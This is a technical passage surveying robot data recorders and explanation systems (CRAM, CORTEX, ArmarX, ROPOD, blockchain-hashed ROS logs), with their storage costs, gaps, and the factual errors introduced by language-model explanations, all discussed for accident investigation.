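The tree can also help explain why something did not happen. Suppose the robot leaves a cup on the table that it should have picked up. The investigator finds the task for moving the cup and looks at its three subplans. If the perception subplan has the status "failed", the robot did not see the cup, and nobody needs to examine the grasping software. In the ethical black box example of a fictional fall at home, investigators had to infer a similar failure from a missing entry.

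Other queries search for a pattern of error. In one example, the robot is supposed to put one cup on the table and another on the counter, but it puts a cup on the table and then moves the same cup to the counter. Each subplan succeeds, so the program reports no failure. The query compares every goal directly below the main task with what the robot believes about the world when the main task ends, and reports any goal that, according to those beliefs, no longer holds. If a person had removed the cup from the counter without the robot noticing, the query would miss it.

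### What the team demonstrated

The evaluation consists mainly of example queries. Mösenlechner and colleagues report that logging did not noticeably slow the robot down and that complex queries about fast-changing data, such as the robot's position, took less than 5 seconds. Simple queries were fast enough to run inside control loops, and a robot could process slower ones while driving. They don't report how many episodes they logged or how large the logs were, saying only that memory was not yet a problem. No one outside the team tried to explain an episode from its log.

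The paper doesn't name the robot either. In the companion paper, *CRAM* (2010), Beetz, Mösenlechner and Tenorth say they were developing the toolkit on TUM Rosie, a mobile robot that handles objects in a kitchen.

Memory would become a problem in a robot that works all day. CRAM supports control loops that run at least ten times a second, and a single position fluent changing at that rate would add 36,000 entries an hour. The log also stays in memory until someone saves it to disk after the plan has finished, so a power cut like the one in the staged exoskeleton accident would erase the episode an investigator needed. Mösenlechner and colleagues mention writing directly to disk as a possible extension, and a recorder would have to do that.

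Winkler, Bálint-Benczédi and colleagues (2016) later used CRAM's logging on real shelves, in *Knowledge-Enabled Robotic Agents for Shelf Replenishment in Cluttered Retail Environments*. A PR2, a two-armed mobile robot, tidied supermarket products while the software recorded the changing information behind its decisions for later analysis. They did not test why-questions. By 2018, according to *KnowRob 2.0*, others could analyse any such records that researchers chose to upload to a public website called openEASE.

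### Goals in the program

All of this works because a CRAM program states its goals explicitly. Beetz and colleagues give a plan for picking up an object and point out that its heading is a desired state of the world, "object in hand", where most programmers would write a command such as "pick up". The robot would move the same way under either heading. But the stated goal goes into the task record when the plan runs, and from there into the log, so nobody has to write an explanation.

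An investigator can also check a subplan's goal against what the robot's sensors registered, because Mösenlechner and colleagues derive facts about the world as far as possible from low-level data, such as contact and pick-up events, and not from the plans' headings. If a heading gives the goal as "object in hand" and the log contains no pick-up, either the heading or the log is wrong.

However, the heading is still a programmer's claim. A careless programmer can give a routine the wrong purpose, and the log will then contain the same error. Programmers can also leave the purpose out. Beetz and colleagues present this as a convenience, since plans for a robot that doesn't need to reason about its own actions can omit the annotations that would let software reconstruct its goals. A standard based on CRAM would have to require these annotations.

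The explicit structure also exposes the program to anyone who reads the log. The full task tree has an entry for every loop, variable assignment and call to a helper routine, along with the location of each step in the code. Anyone with enough logs could reconstruct much of the plan, which breaks the black-box principle. This didn't matter to the Munich team, which published CRAM as open-source software, but a company might well refuse to hand over such a log. It could release only the goals, outcomes and beliefs, but even this shorter version would show competitors how the robot divides up its work.

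### Results without reasons

CRAM's log contains much less detail below the level of the plan. Separate modules handle perception, navigation and manipulation, and Mösenlechner and colleagues write that these "appear as black boxes to the plan". A navigation module receives a description of a destination, reports its progress, and then signals success or failure. The log can record these messages, but not why the module chose one route over another.

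Winkler and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. In one of their twenty shelf arrangements, the vision software missed the lower objects in two stacks. The resulting plan moved only three objects and was the best-scoring of all twenty, but it would have left the shelf in the wrong order. The plan was sensible given the robot's beliefs. Only the camera image shows the missed objects, and it doesn't show why the software missed them.

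The gap grows as learned components do more of the work. In *LogLook* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra plans a robot arm's actions and can delegate a subgoal to a learned controller. It gives the controller a short phrase, a target point in the image and a limit on the number of steps, and gets back a trace of how low the gripper went and how far its fingers were open. An investigator could tell from this trace that the fingers had closed on nothing, but not why the controller had reached for that spot. The planner is also learned. It writes a free-text note with each action, which may be useful evidence, but weaker evidence than a CRAM goal, which is part of the program that produced the action.

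### The "why did you do that?" button

*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that answers a user's questions from a similar log. The prototype works with software agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger and a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may use the plan. The log records when the agent checks a guard, selects a plan, performs an action, or takes on a new goal or belief.

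To explain an action, the software works backwards to the most recent selection of a plan that contained it, then to the guard that was true and the event that triggered the plan. The agent may be working on several jobs in turn, so each job has a number that keeps the search within that job. By default the explanation stops at the selected plan or the event that started the job, and the user can click to go further back. In one example, the user can ask why a robot lifting rubble believed it was at position (5, 5). A small dictionary translates the program's expressions into ordinary English.

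CRAM's cupboard query matches a belief to an action by time, whereas the guard logged here shows that the agent tested a particular belief before selecting the plan. But a true guard doesn't explain why the agent preferred one plan to another whose guard was also true. By default the agent takes whichever plan comes first in the program, a reason that users are unlikely to guess. When a belief came from a sensor, the explanation labels it "percept" and goes no further.

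Koeman and colleagues also tried the method on a program that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route based on wind and risk tolerance. The program's developers thought the explanations would help its users, who are experts in drones and inspection, but the users did not evaluate them. The prototype also can't explain why something did not happen.

The paper gives no figures for overhead, but its logging method comes from Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, who did measure it. They ran four agents in a fast-moving computer game, ten times for one minute under each method, and counted how many decision cycles the agents completed. The figures are averages for the four agents together:

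| What the log stored | Cycles per minute | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Inputs only | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Inputs and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus locations in the program | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Every state in full | 316 | 1,560 MB |

In this direct comparison, a change log slowed the agents by about 10 percent, even with program locations included, while full snapshots slowed them by 90 percent and took 74 times the space. Logging only the inputs added almost no overhead, but then replay is the only way to recover an earlier state, and an agent that makes random choices may behave differently when replayed. The figures may not apply exactly to the button, which uses a different agent language and logs more kinds of event, or to a robot with cameras.

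Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker also checked whether logging changed what the agents did, which is the concern behind the ethical black box's one-way data flow. They tested 126 student-written systems in almost 23,000 runs, and every failure that occurred without logging also occurred with it. Some failures in multi-agent systems took up to 300 runs to reappear, so an investigator without a log of the original run could repeat the scenario for days without seeing the fault.

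## Working-memory snapshots in CORTEX

CRAM's log can show what a robot believed when it opened a cupboard, but an investigator still has to work out which belief mattered. CORTEX, a software architecture for care robots, is meant to record this by logging events together with their causes. A team from the universities of Málaga and Umeå describes it in *Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot*, published in August 2025. Their robot logs its working memory at two levels of detail and answers questions from the shorter record, using a language model to phrase the answers.

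### One graph for all the programs

CORTEX splits the robot's software into agents, separate programs for jobs such as detecting people, recognising speech or choosing the next task. The agents all read and write one shared graph, which is the robot's working memory. They don't send each other messages, and no central program controls them. When the vision agent adds a person to the graph, any other agent can react.

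Each node represents something the robot tracks, such as a person or a room, and can hold raw sensor data. Two types of arc, geometric and symbolic, connect the nodes. A geometric arc holds the estimated position and orientation of one thing relative to another, with a covariance matrix for the uncertainty of the estimate. A symbolic arc holds a fact, such as that the robot is following the therapist. One structure can therefore contain raw values, merged values and the current task, which is most of what an investigator needs.

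This design also makes recording easy. The agents communicate only through the graph, so a program that copies every change to the graph captures everything that passes between them. It doesn't capture what happens inside an agent, which the black-box principle allows. If the vision agent mistakes a coat stand for a person, the recording includes the person added to the graph but not the processing that led to the mistake.

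The lower level of the record logs changes to every node and arc. The upper level, which the team calls the causal log, is a table of selected events, each with a time and its causes. A dedicated agent watches the graph and adds a row when one occurs. Programmers choose the events at design time, mostly from the robot's behaviour trees, programs that arrange a task as a branching series of checks and actions. The paper calls the entries "snapshots", but they don't copy the graph.

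These rows come from the paper's sample table:

```
TIME         EVENT                          CAUSE
1727679130   Speech.command = follow        Speech_recognition = follow
1727679133   Robot.task = following         Speech.command = follow
1727679252   Robot.task_abort = following   Robot.lost(therapist)
1727679252   Robot.task = alarm             Robot.task_abort = following
```

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The robot follows the therapist for 119 seconds, loses sight of them and switches to an alarm task. The last two rows have the same time, so only their order in the table shows that the abort came first. Whole seconds are too coarse for many accidents; the invented delivery robot went from sensor reading to wheel command in 30 milliseconds.

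### A care robot stops following

The paper's main example is a longer run in which a therapist wants the robot to carry some medicine:

1. The robot wakes up and starts exploring.
2. The vision agent detects a person and identifies them as a therapist.
3. An infrared sensor on the robot's tray detects an object, and the software concludes that the therapist has put the medicine there.
4. Having detected someone it knows, the robot switches to its "interaction" task and waits for a command.
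5. The therapist says "follow", and the robot starts following.
6. The battery runs low, and the robot detects three people around it and along its path.
7. An agent that monitors how well the task is going judges the path unsafe and the battery too low to finish easily. It aborts the task, and the robot announces that it cannot continue.
8. The robot returns to "interaction". The therapist says "explain" and asks why it stopped.

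The third step could mislead an investigator because the infrared sensor can detect that something is on the tray but not what it is. A coffee cup would give the same reading as the medicine. If the wrong item reached a patient, a row stating that the medicine was on the tray would record only the software's conclusion.

The causal log lists the two causes of the abort in the seventh step but doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. The monitoring agent calculates separate measures for the mission, remaining power and path safety. To find out whether a fully charged robot would have kept going, an investigator would need those values and their limits, or a replay with only the battery level changed.

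Galeas, Bensch and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized causal explanations of a robot’s behavior*, a companion paper from the same group, define a row of the causal log as a rule with a time stamp:

t: α₁, α₂, …, αₖ → β

At time t, conditions α₁ to αₖ were all true and caused event β. "Caused" means that the program was written to do β when these conditions held. This is the same kind of evidence as the guards in the "Why did you do that?" button.

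Each condition also has a link to the most recent earlier row in which it appears as an event. In the companion paper's sample log, the robot asks a care-home resident called Alberto to order food. One condition is that he has no therapy due. Its link leads to the row where that became true, then to the row where his therapy started, and from there to the conditions for starting it. An investigator can keep following the links until there are no earlier causes, usually at something the robot perceived.

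If a programmer leaves an event off the list, a link may point to an older row or to none. The times also need checking, because the links use row numbers and the linking rule would not detect a wrong time in a real log. In the sample log, the row in which Alberto's therapy stops being due is dated more than five and a half hours before the row that caused it, though this is probably a mistake in an illustrative table.

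Galeas and colleagues define perceptions as having no cause in the log because they depend on the outside world. But the sample in the August paper gives two causes for detecting the therapist: the therapist was in front of the robot, and the lights were on. The camera needs light to recognise a face, so an investigator would want to know whether a sensor measured the light or a programmer assumed it was there.

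### Effects that enable and effects that demand

The idea of linking actions by their effects comes from automated planning. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) describes causal links as a record of the role each step plays in reaching the goal. If the goal is for an object to be painted, a link from the painting step to the goal shows what that step is for. More generally, an effect e links action a to a later action b if:

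e ∈ eff(a) and e ∈ pre(b)

Here eff(a) is the set of effects of a, and pre(b) is the set of conditions that must hold before b. Opening a cupboard leaves it open, which is a condition for taking out the cup. A robot can therefore explain that it opened the cupboard to take out the cup.

Lindner and Olz argued in 2022 that such explanations can be counter-intuitive, because the links don't distinguish between actions that enable a later action and actions that require one. If a robot passes too close to someone and then apologises, the formula links the two actions because passing too close is a condition for the apology. Read like the cupboard link, this would mean that the robot passed too close in order to apologise.

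They therefore separate two roles. An effect is a "demander" if it makes an extra action necessary and the robot could have reached its goal without the effect, as with the apology. A condition that is not a demander is a "proper enabler", as with the open cupboard. The same effect can both enable and demand.

In the medicine run, the therapist's command enables the robot to follow. The low battery and the people in the path require it to stop, and stopping requires an announcement. The CORTEX team argues that because their log records a forced change of task as a change, an explanation won't present the new task as one the robot had intended.

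This is only partly convincing. The table has one column for causes, and the software's raw explanations use the same "Cause" and "Effect" labels for both roles. A reader has to infer from the word "abort" that nobody planned the alarm. An extra column could record the role. The distinction matters for repairs because a robot that stops in order to raise an alarm has a different problem from one that raises an alarm because it had to stop.

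### Snapshots, changes or selected events

CORTEX uses a change log and selected events, but a designer could also save full snapshots of the graph. To compare the three methods, suppose the graph has 500 entries of 100 bytes each, and 50 of them change every second.

A full snapshot takes 50,000 bytes, so ten a second would fill 1.8 GB an hour. A change log would need 5,000 bytes a second, or 18 MB an hour, which is a hundredth of the space. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker measured a similar difference in software agents. But rebuilding the state after an hour would mean applying 180,000 changes in order. One full snapshot a minute would add only 3 MB an hour and reduce the number of changes to apply to 3,000 at most.

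| | Full snapshots | Change log | Selected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in the invented example | 1.8 GB an hour | 18 MB an hour | One or two kilobytes for a run like the medicine run |
| Rebuilding a past state | Read the nearest snapshot | Start from a known state and apply every change | Impossible beyond the listed events |
| An event nobody foresaw | Kept if its effects last until the next snapshot | Kept if it changed the graph | Lost |
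| Causes | Left to the investigator | Left to the investigator | Recorded with each event |

The change log saves space only if most of the graph stays the same from moment to moment. A camera image changes with every frame, so the log has to store each one in full, as a snapshot would.

The biggest weakness of logging only selected events is that the log misses events no one foresaw. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on a wet floor while it is following the therapist, and it drifts into a wall. If no programmer has defined a "slipping" event, the causal log shows the robot following normally. The change log contains the estimated positions and their uncertainty, which may reveal the drift. The team acknowledges that fixing events at design time limits the system to tasks and questions its programmers anticipated.

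People also ask about things that did not happen. To test whether the software could guess a speaker's role, Galeas and colleagues had 30 participants invent questions for a robot. One asked why the robot had not reminded their father about physiotherapy earlier, and another asked why it had taken John's food order before theirs. Neither question is about the cause of a single logged event, so no row in the causal log answers either one.

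The software also looks up only the most recent matching event. If the robot had abandoned two walks that morning, the software would answer a question about the first with the causes of the second. An investigator could avoid this problem by reading the table directly.

The two levels would work best together. An investigator could find the row for the abort in the causal log, then use the change log to rebuild the graph for the seconds around it. The CORTEX software doesn't do this, since its explanations use only the upper level. The paper doesn't report how much storage either level takes.

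### Measured costs in ArmarX

Peller-Konrad and colleagues measured memory speed in ArmarX, the software of the ARMAR humanoid robots, and found that sending even a small data object to the memory takes at least 100 microseconds. Another program can read a moderately complex object of 33 bytes from the memory more than 160 times a second, which they consider fast enough for modern motion control.

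A few functions need data faster than the memory can supply it, including the emergency stop and the checks that keep the robot from hitting itself. ArmarX lets these use direct connections that bypass the memory. A recorder that copies only the memory could therefore miss the emergency-stop data, which an accident investigator would particularly want.

To measure storage, Peller-Konrad and colleagues recorded the ARMAR-III robot picking up and placing objects in a kitchen. The data included images from two cameras at 20 frames a second, the positions and speeds of 43 joints, the robot's plans, and the locations of objects.

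| Stage | Megabytes per second | Approximate total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35.665 | 3 terabytes |
| Filtered and compressed while the robot runs | 0.213 | Under 20 gigabytes |
| Compressed further by a neural network while the robot is idle | 0.00383 | A third of a gigabyte |

The first reduction, of 99.4 percent, discards evidence by keeping only five records a second, so anything that appears for less than a fifth of a second may be lost. After the remaining reduction, five pairs of pictures a second leave at most about 21,000 bytes for each picture, down from 921,600. The software stores the pictures as PNG, a lossless format that rarely shrinks photographs nearly that much. Some further filtering or downscaling probably contributed, and an investigator would have to find out what it removed.

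The neural network at the last stage is an autoencoder, which reduces a picture to a short list of numbers and then generates an approximation of the picture from them. Peller-Konrad and colleagues measured the quality of these approximations in decibels, where a higher value means a smaller average error. On recordings kept out of the training data, the averages ranged from 44 to 53 decibels. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, 44 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 1.6.

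An average can hide a serious local error. Suppose the network reproduces a picture perfectly except for a distant crate, which disappears. If the crate covers a thousandth of the picture and differs from its background by 50 brightness levels, the score is still 44 decibels. The decoder also fills in details from what it learned in training, so its output may look plausible but not match the original. ArmarX users can turn off the filtering and allow only lossless compression. A recorder should use that setting at least for the minutes around an accident.

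ArmarX's working memory also helps investigators because programs can add or update entries but cannot remove them, as *A Memory System for Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Tërnava, 2025) describes. The memory stores late data under its original time stamp, so it doesn't replace newer information. Entries can still be lost, because the memory itself moves old data to long-term storage and may later compress or delete it to free space.

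ArmarX can also link an object's estimated position to the images the software used to calculate it. Unlike CORTEX's links between events, these links connect an estimate to its raw values. For the delivery robot that hit the crate, such a link would connect the merged distance of 2.1 m to the two conflicting readings.

### Summaries of long histories

A robot that works for months produces far more records than a language model can read at once. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann et al., 2024) addresses this with H-EMV, which arranges a robot's history in five layers: raw data, scene graphs, events, goals and a summary. A language model starts from the higher layers and opens lower ones only where a question requires it, which limits how much text it has to process.

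Unlike CORTEX's explanations, the search lets an investigator reach the raw data. But Bärmann and colleagues warn that errors can spread from one component to another and that the search has no performance guarantees. If a summary in one layer leaves out a near-collision, for example, the model may never open the branch that contains it.

A successor, H²-EMV, also forgets some of what it has stored. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a test on 20.5 hours of recordings from the ARMAR-7 robot, using questions people had prepared about them. Forgetting makes sense for a robot with limited storage, but in an investigation it raises the same problem as choosing events at design time, because the software has to predict what will matter before anyone knows there will be an accident.

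### Three people or "more than four"

CORTEX uses its log to answer questions aloud. Speech recognition transcribes the question, and a classifier matches it to an event. The software looks up the latest row for that event and replaces the event and its causes with stock sentences written by a programmer. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then shortens this raw explanation and adapts it to the listener, who might be a therapist, a technician or a resident.

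The team built the causal log partly because nobody can guarantee that a language model will answer correctly when it draws on a robot's whole history. But a language model still writes the final text, and one of the paper's examples shows how this can lead to errors.

After the medicine run, the therapist asks why the path was unsafe. The logged cause is three people in the robot's field of view, but the cause in the stock sentence for the event is "more than four persons". The raw explanation contains both, so it contradicts itself. The language model's answer has the three people "exceeding the safety threshold", which the raw explanation doesn't support because the only limit in it is four.

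The contradiction probably comes from the stock sentence, which gives the same reason however many people the robot detects. But the software's real limit may be lower than four and the sentence out of date. The number of people may also have changed between the safety check and the log entry, or the robot may have stopped when its own rule required it to continue. These explanations would need different repairs, and an investigator can't tell which is right without knowing the limit.

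A technician reading the raw explanation would see that something was wrong, but the therapist hears only the final answer and would not. The answer about why the robot stopped following is even less informative. It refers to "too many people" without giving a number, and adds that the robot stopped because of its battery "to prevent any potential risks", a purpose missing from the raw explanation.

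The companion paper already describes most of what is needed to fix this problem. Its stock sentences have placeholders that the software fills with people's names. Adding similar placeholders for the number of people and the limit would put the logged values into the sentence, so a count of three could never appear as "more than four".

The companion paper also offers more examples of errors that a language model adds. Galeas and colleagues generated four versions of each answer by giving the model different combinations of the raw explanation, the question and the listener's role. They then asked 30 people, mostly staff at a University of Málaga electronics department, to choose the best. Several of the winners changed the facts:

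| Raw explanation | Winning answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alberto had not ordered any food | He "had not eaten yet" | 100% |
| The robot asked Alberto for his menu choices | The robot "selected the menu for Alberto" | 70% |
| The robot moved to random places looking for tasks | It was looking for ways to help the father, perhaps with his medication schedule | 87% |

The difference between not ordering and not eating could matter a great deal if Alberto had diabetes and fell ill that afternoon.

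The versions are also inconsistent. In some, Alberto had just finished therapy, while in others he had no therapy scheduled. A stock sentence in the raw explanation covers both cases, with no therapy scheduled "or" therapy just completed. Another part resolves the ambiguity by recording that the robot had ended the therapy, but some versions don't reflect this.

### What the participants rated

Galeas and colleagues report that the version using the raw explanation, the question and the role won 72 percent of the 360 choices. They conclude that listeners prefer personalised answers, which seems right. They also claim that their approach preserves factual accuracy, but their examples contradict this. Participants were supposed to consider whether an answer identified cause and effect correctly, yet all 30 chose the answer that turned "not ordered" into "not eaten".

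The August paper reports a separate evaluation, also with 30 participants. Seventeen were men and 13 were women. Six were under 30, five were 30 to 44, 13 were 45 to 60, and six were over 60. They rated three questions and answers from the medicine run in an online questionnaire. Its five items, scored from 1 to 5, covered clarity, completeness, accurate terminology and suitable language. The team reports generally high marks, with occasional failures in terminology, and concludes that the answers are adequate.

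The three answers included the one about three people exceeding the threshold. The high marks are useful evidence that the answers are easy to understand, but an investigator needs to know whether they are correct. Rating an explanation as clear does not test whether it matches what the robot did, and someone who sees only a fluent answer cannot tell that a number is missing.

*Learning to Forget* uses a better test for this purpose, because it scores answers as correct or partially correct. A test for CORTEX could go further by planting errors in the stock sentences and counting how often the final answers reveal them.

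A recorder could save just the rows and stock sentences, and an investigator could later generate a readable account on another computer and check it against them. The robot would then not have to write the prose itself. On the robot's own computer, with the vision software running, transcribing the therapist's question took 2.1 seconds and generating the answer took another 4.4. The load on the graphics processor reached 99 percent for a few seconds.

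## Add-on recorders for service robots

CRAM and CORTEX can log a robot's beliefs because their designers built them around explicit plans or a shared graph. Most robots have neither, so developers who want a recorder have to add it from outside, usually by copying the messages that the robot's programs send one another.

The Robot Operating System (ROS), the most widely used framework for robot software, makes it easy to add a recorder. In ROS, each program publishes messages on named channels called topics, and any other program can subscribe to them. A laser driver, for example, might publish its distances on a topic called "scan". A recorder subscribes like any other program, so nobody has to rewrite the existing programs to add it. But each program keeps its own part of the robot's working memory, and the recorder receives only what the programs publish.

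### A Raspberry Pi on a hospital robot

Engineers in the European project ROPOD designed wheeled robots to work together to move beds and trolleys around a hospital. Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, describe an early recorder for these robots. They wanted a device that had its own power supply, did not interfere with the robot, and needed only small changes to work on another robot. The prototype is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a database on its SD card.

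The recorder reads messages from ROS, EtherCAT (a wired network for motors and similar hardware) and Zyre (which computers use to exchange messages over a local network). Each system has its own filter, a program that drops data when the signal has barely changed, converts the rest to a common format and writes it to the database. The recorder logs only the topics and other data listed in a configuration file, which can also set a maximum frequency for each topic. To move the recorder to a new robot, an engineer edits this file and writes a filter for any message system the recorder doesn't yet handle.

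An investigator can use the EtherCAT connection to check whether a command from the software reached the motors. The sample obstacle record in the ethical black box draft doesn't allow that check.

ROS messages often have several levels, and the filter flattens them. A message about the robot's pose, meaning its position and orientation, changes like this:

```
AS PUBLISHED          AS STORED
                      timestamp
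position
    x                 position_x
    y                 position_y
    z                 position_z
orientation
    x                 orientation_x
    y                 orientation_y
    z                 orientation_z
    w                 orientation_w
```

The four orientation numbers form a quaternion, a standard way of describing which way an object faces. Flattening keeps every value and makes searching easier. For example, an investigator can find every moment when position_x was above 4 metres without knowing how the original message was organised.

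Mitrevski and colleagues planned to copy the data to a central server whenever a robot finished a mission and returned to its charging station. They had tested the system only in a laboratory that imitated the hospital and had not yet measured how much storage it would need.

### Small changes and missing times

Dropping small changes saves space, but how much evidence is lost depends on what the filter compares. Suppose the filter ignores any change in position of less than 1 cm, and the robot reports its position ten times a second. If the filter compares each new position with the last one it stored, the logged position is always less than 1 cm off. If it compares each position with the one just before, a robot that drifts sideways by half a centimetre per message never triggers a new entry, and after a minute the log still shows it at its starting point, 3 metres away. The ROPOD paper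 doesn't specify which comparison the filter makes.

A small change can decide what a robot does. The delivery robot in the invented example stops when the merged distance falls below 1.0 m. If the filter ignores changes of less than 5 cm and the distance drops from 1.01 m to 0.99 m, the last stored value is 1.01 m, and the robot appears to have stopped for no reason. A filter should therefore store every value that crosses a limit in the robot's rules, but an engineer who didn't write the robot's software may not know those limits.

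Filtering also makes gaps in the log ambiguous, because a sensor with no new entries may be broken or its readings may not have changed. ROPOD's component monitors, small programs that continuously report whether parts of the robot are working, partly solve this problem. One monitor checks whether the operating system can find the laser scanners, and a "heartbeat" monitor checks whether the scanners' drivers are publishing messages. If the recorder stores these reports, an investigator can tell an unchanging scene from a failed scanner.

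The recorder normally stores the time given in the message, but if there isn't one, it uses its own clock. The pose message above has no time field, so its timestamp would come from the recorder. That time is when the recorder handled the message, which may be later than when the robot measured its position.

The robot's clock and the recorder's clock may also disagree. In the invented example, the laser reading has the time 14:03:07.200, and the wheel command follows 30 milliseconds later. Suppose the robot timestamps the reading but not the command, so the recorder timestamps the command with its own clock, which is 50 milliseconds slow. The log then puts the command at 14:03:07.180, 20 milliseconds before the reading, and an investigator might conclude that the robot had ignored its sensors.

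There is a realistic risk that a Raspberry Pi's clock will differ from the robot's. Most models have no battery-backed clock and set the time over a network, and Mitrevski and colleagues expected parts of the hospital to have no network coverage. The stored pose has only one time field and no record of which clock supplied the value. Storing each message's arrival time next to its own timestamp would solve most of the problem, because the difference between the clocks could be estimated from messages with both times.

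### Recorders in Darmstadt and Munich

*A Modular and Portable Black Box Recorder for Increased Transparency* (Schmidt, Kirchhoff and von Stryk, 2022) describes another portable recorder, built at TU Darmstadt. The team based its requirements on earlier research, designed it in modules and released an open-source version. They intended it to help find the causes of incidents, clarify who was responsible and improve users' understanding of the robot. They evaluated it on data from real robots, which can show whether a recorder copes with real message traffic. Testing whether the log is enough to explain an accident requires human investigators, as in the RoboTIPS mock accidents.

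In *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (2023), Skerlj, Braun and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Graz describe a recording tool for GARMI, a humanoid care robot. They derived four technical requirements for it from interviews, fieldwork, and ethical and legal analysis. The tool records and visualises interactions between people and the robot so that people without technical training can help work out who was responsible. They also designed it to meet European rules on medical devices and data protection.

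The recorder captures a whole care session, such as a rehabilitation exercise, and shows it in virtual, anonymised form, according to Medical Xpress' *More transparency needed in human-robot interactions in nursing care, researchers say* (2024). Svenja Breuer, one of the researchers, says this makes it possible to understand why something went wrong. But a virtual replay of movements doesn't show the software's internal model of the situation.

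Anonymising the display may also conceal evidence, such as a patient wincing before the robot let go of an arm. That evidence is permanently lost if the recorder anonymises data before storing them. Anonymising only the display would still let an authorised investigator see the original, but the recorder would then hold sensitive pictures of patients.

A commercial recorder for robots, Forcesteed's AKASHI (April 2026), rests on the company's own claims.

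### Making the log tamper-evident

A robotics group at the University of León in Spain addressed forgery, which the checksum in the ethical black box draft does little to prevent. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorder for ROS robots that saves messages from 15 topics in a Rosbag, the standard ROS recording file. The recorder also hashes some messages and stores the hashes on a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers.

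The hashes form a chain. The recorder starts with 32 random bytes and hashes them to get h₀. For each message it protects, it joins the previous hash to the new message and hashes the result:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Msgᵢ)

The sign ‖ means "joined to". Because each hash depends on the one before, changing a protected message changes its own hash and every later one. A toy version starting at 42 illustrates this. Each new "hash" is the previous one multiplied by 7, plus the new reading in tenths of a metre, with only the last two digits kept.

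| Entry | Original chain | Chain after a forger changes the camera reading to 2.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42 | 42 |
| Laser, 2.4 m | 18 | 18 |
| Camera, 0.9 m | 35 | 50 |
| Merged distance, 2.1 m | 66 | 71 |

The forger has altered only the camera reading, but the hash of the merged distance changes too. Because the hash in this example has only a hundred possible values, a forger could easily find another reading that gives the same hash. The León recorder uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

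A chain stored only beside the log would offer little protection. The formula is public, so a forger could change the reading and recalculate all the later hashes. The recorder therefore sends the hashes elsewhere while the robot is running:

1. It collects hashes until they fill a transaction, a single entry to the blockchain.
2. It signs the transaction with a private key, which identifies the sender.
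3. A smart contract, a small program on the blockchain, checks that the sender is its owner and stores each hash with the number of the block that contains it.
4. An investigator later recalculates the chain from the Rosbag and looks up the results on the blockchain. If one is missing, somebody has altered a protected message at or before that point, or the file has lost one.

To do this, the investigator needs the starting value and the list of protected messages, but not the manufacturer's program. Anyone can check whether the smart contract holds a particular hash. The blockchain stores only hashes, so the messages stay private, but it can't be used to restore a lost recording.

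The earlier *Black Block Recorder* (White and Caiazza, 2019) also combined ROS recordings with a shared ledger. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues say it uses a blockchain with restricted membership, and warn that authorised members of such a network could change a block and recalculate the ones that follow. They chose Ethereum instead, a public blockchain where no single organisation controls the copies.

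### Most messages have no hash

The León recorder hashes only some messages, because more frequent hashing protects the log better against forgery but makes the recorder lose more data. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues tested it with one hash for every 10, 25, 50 or 100 messages, and with intervals that varied by topic. They compared the number of messages recorded with the number recorded without hashing. With one hash per 100 messages, the recorder lost less than 5 percent of messages, even on topics with more than 300 messages a second. With one per 10, it could lose more than 30 percent on topics with around 100 messages a second or more.

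Changes are detectable only in messages with hashes, although the team concludes that the system guarantees that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. If one message in 100 has a hash, a forger could change any of the other 99 without affecting the chain. The table below shows how long each topic goes between protected messages, based on the team's average rates and message sizes and assuming that the recorder counts each topic separately.

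| Content of the topic | Messages per second | Data per second | Time between protected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures | 25.6 | 26.5 MB | 3.9 s |
| Laser distances | 47.2 | 417 kB | 2.1 s |
| Speed commands | 18.2 | 2.7 kB | 5.5 s |
| Estimated position | 1.9 | 2.0 kB | 52 s |
| Steps of the behaviour tree | 2.7 | 0.9 kB | 36 s |
| Planned route | 0.9 | 3.4 kB | 113 s |

The protection is weakest for behaviour-tree messages, which an investigator most needs because the behaviour tree determines the robot's next step. With one hash per 100 messages, a forger could rewrite half a minute of its decisions. The varying intervals are better but still protect only one behaviour-tree message in ten.

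Protecting every decision by hashing each behaviour-tree message would take only 2.7 hashes a second. The busiest topic, which publishes the positions of the robot's parts 387 times a second, takes 3.9 hashes a second even with one hash per 100 messages. Since the recorder allows a separate interval for each topic, an engineer could protect every decision and every planned route by changing the settings. The recorder could also cover every message by hashing each second of the recording as a single block, though it would have to process about 27.6 MB of data each second.

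At that rate, the recording takes up about 99 GB an hour, of which the camera accounts for 96 percent.

The other measured overheads were low. Processor use by ordinary programs stayed around 30 percent with or without hashing, memory use differed by at most 0.5 GB, and network traffic stayed below 0.20 MB a second. The versions with hashes wrote about as much to disk as the version without, or less. The team takes this as evidence that hashing adds no bottleneck, but losing messages also reduces how much a recorder writes to disk.

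These figures come from 108 simulated runs of a robot driving through a virtual hospital. The team ran them on a server with six processor cores and 64 GB of memory, using a program that imitates Ethereum. A small computer on a real robot might lose more messages. The real Ethereum network charges for transactions and takes time to add them to a block, and a robot in a lift may have no connection. Until the hashes leave the robot, anyone who controls its software can change the messages and the chain.

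### False entries stay false

A hash protects a message from later changes but does not test whether the message was true. The merged distance of 2.1 m in the invented example was already misleading when the robot computed it, and a perfect chain of hashes would preserve it. The chain would also preserve a false reading from a damaged sensor, a timestamp from a slow clock, or a message that a virus publishes under the laser driver's name.

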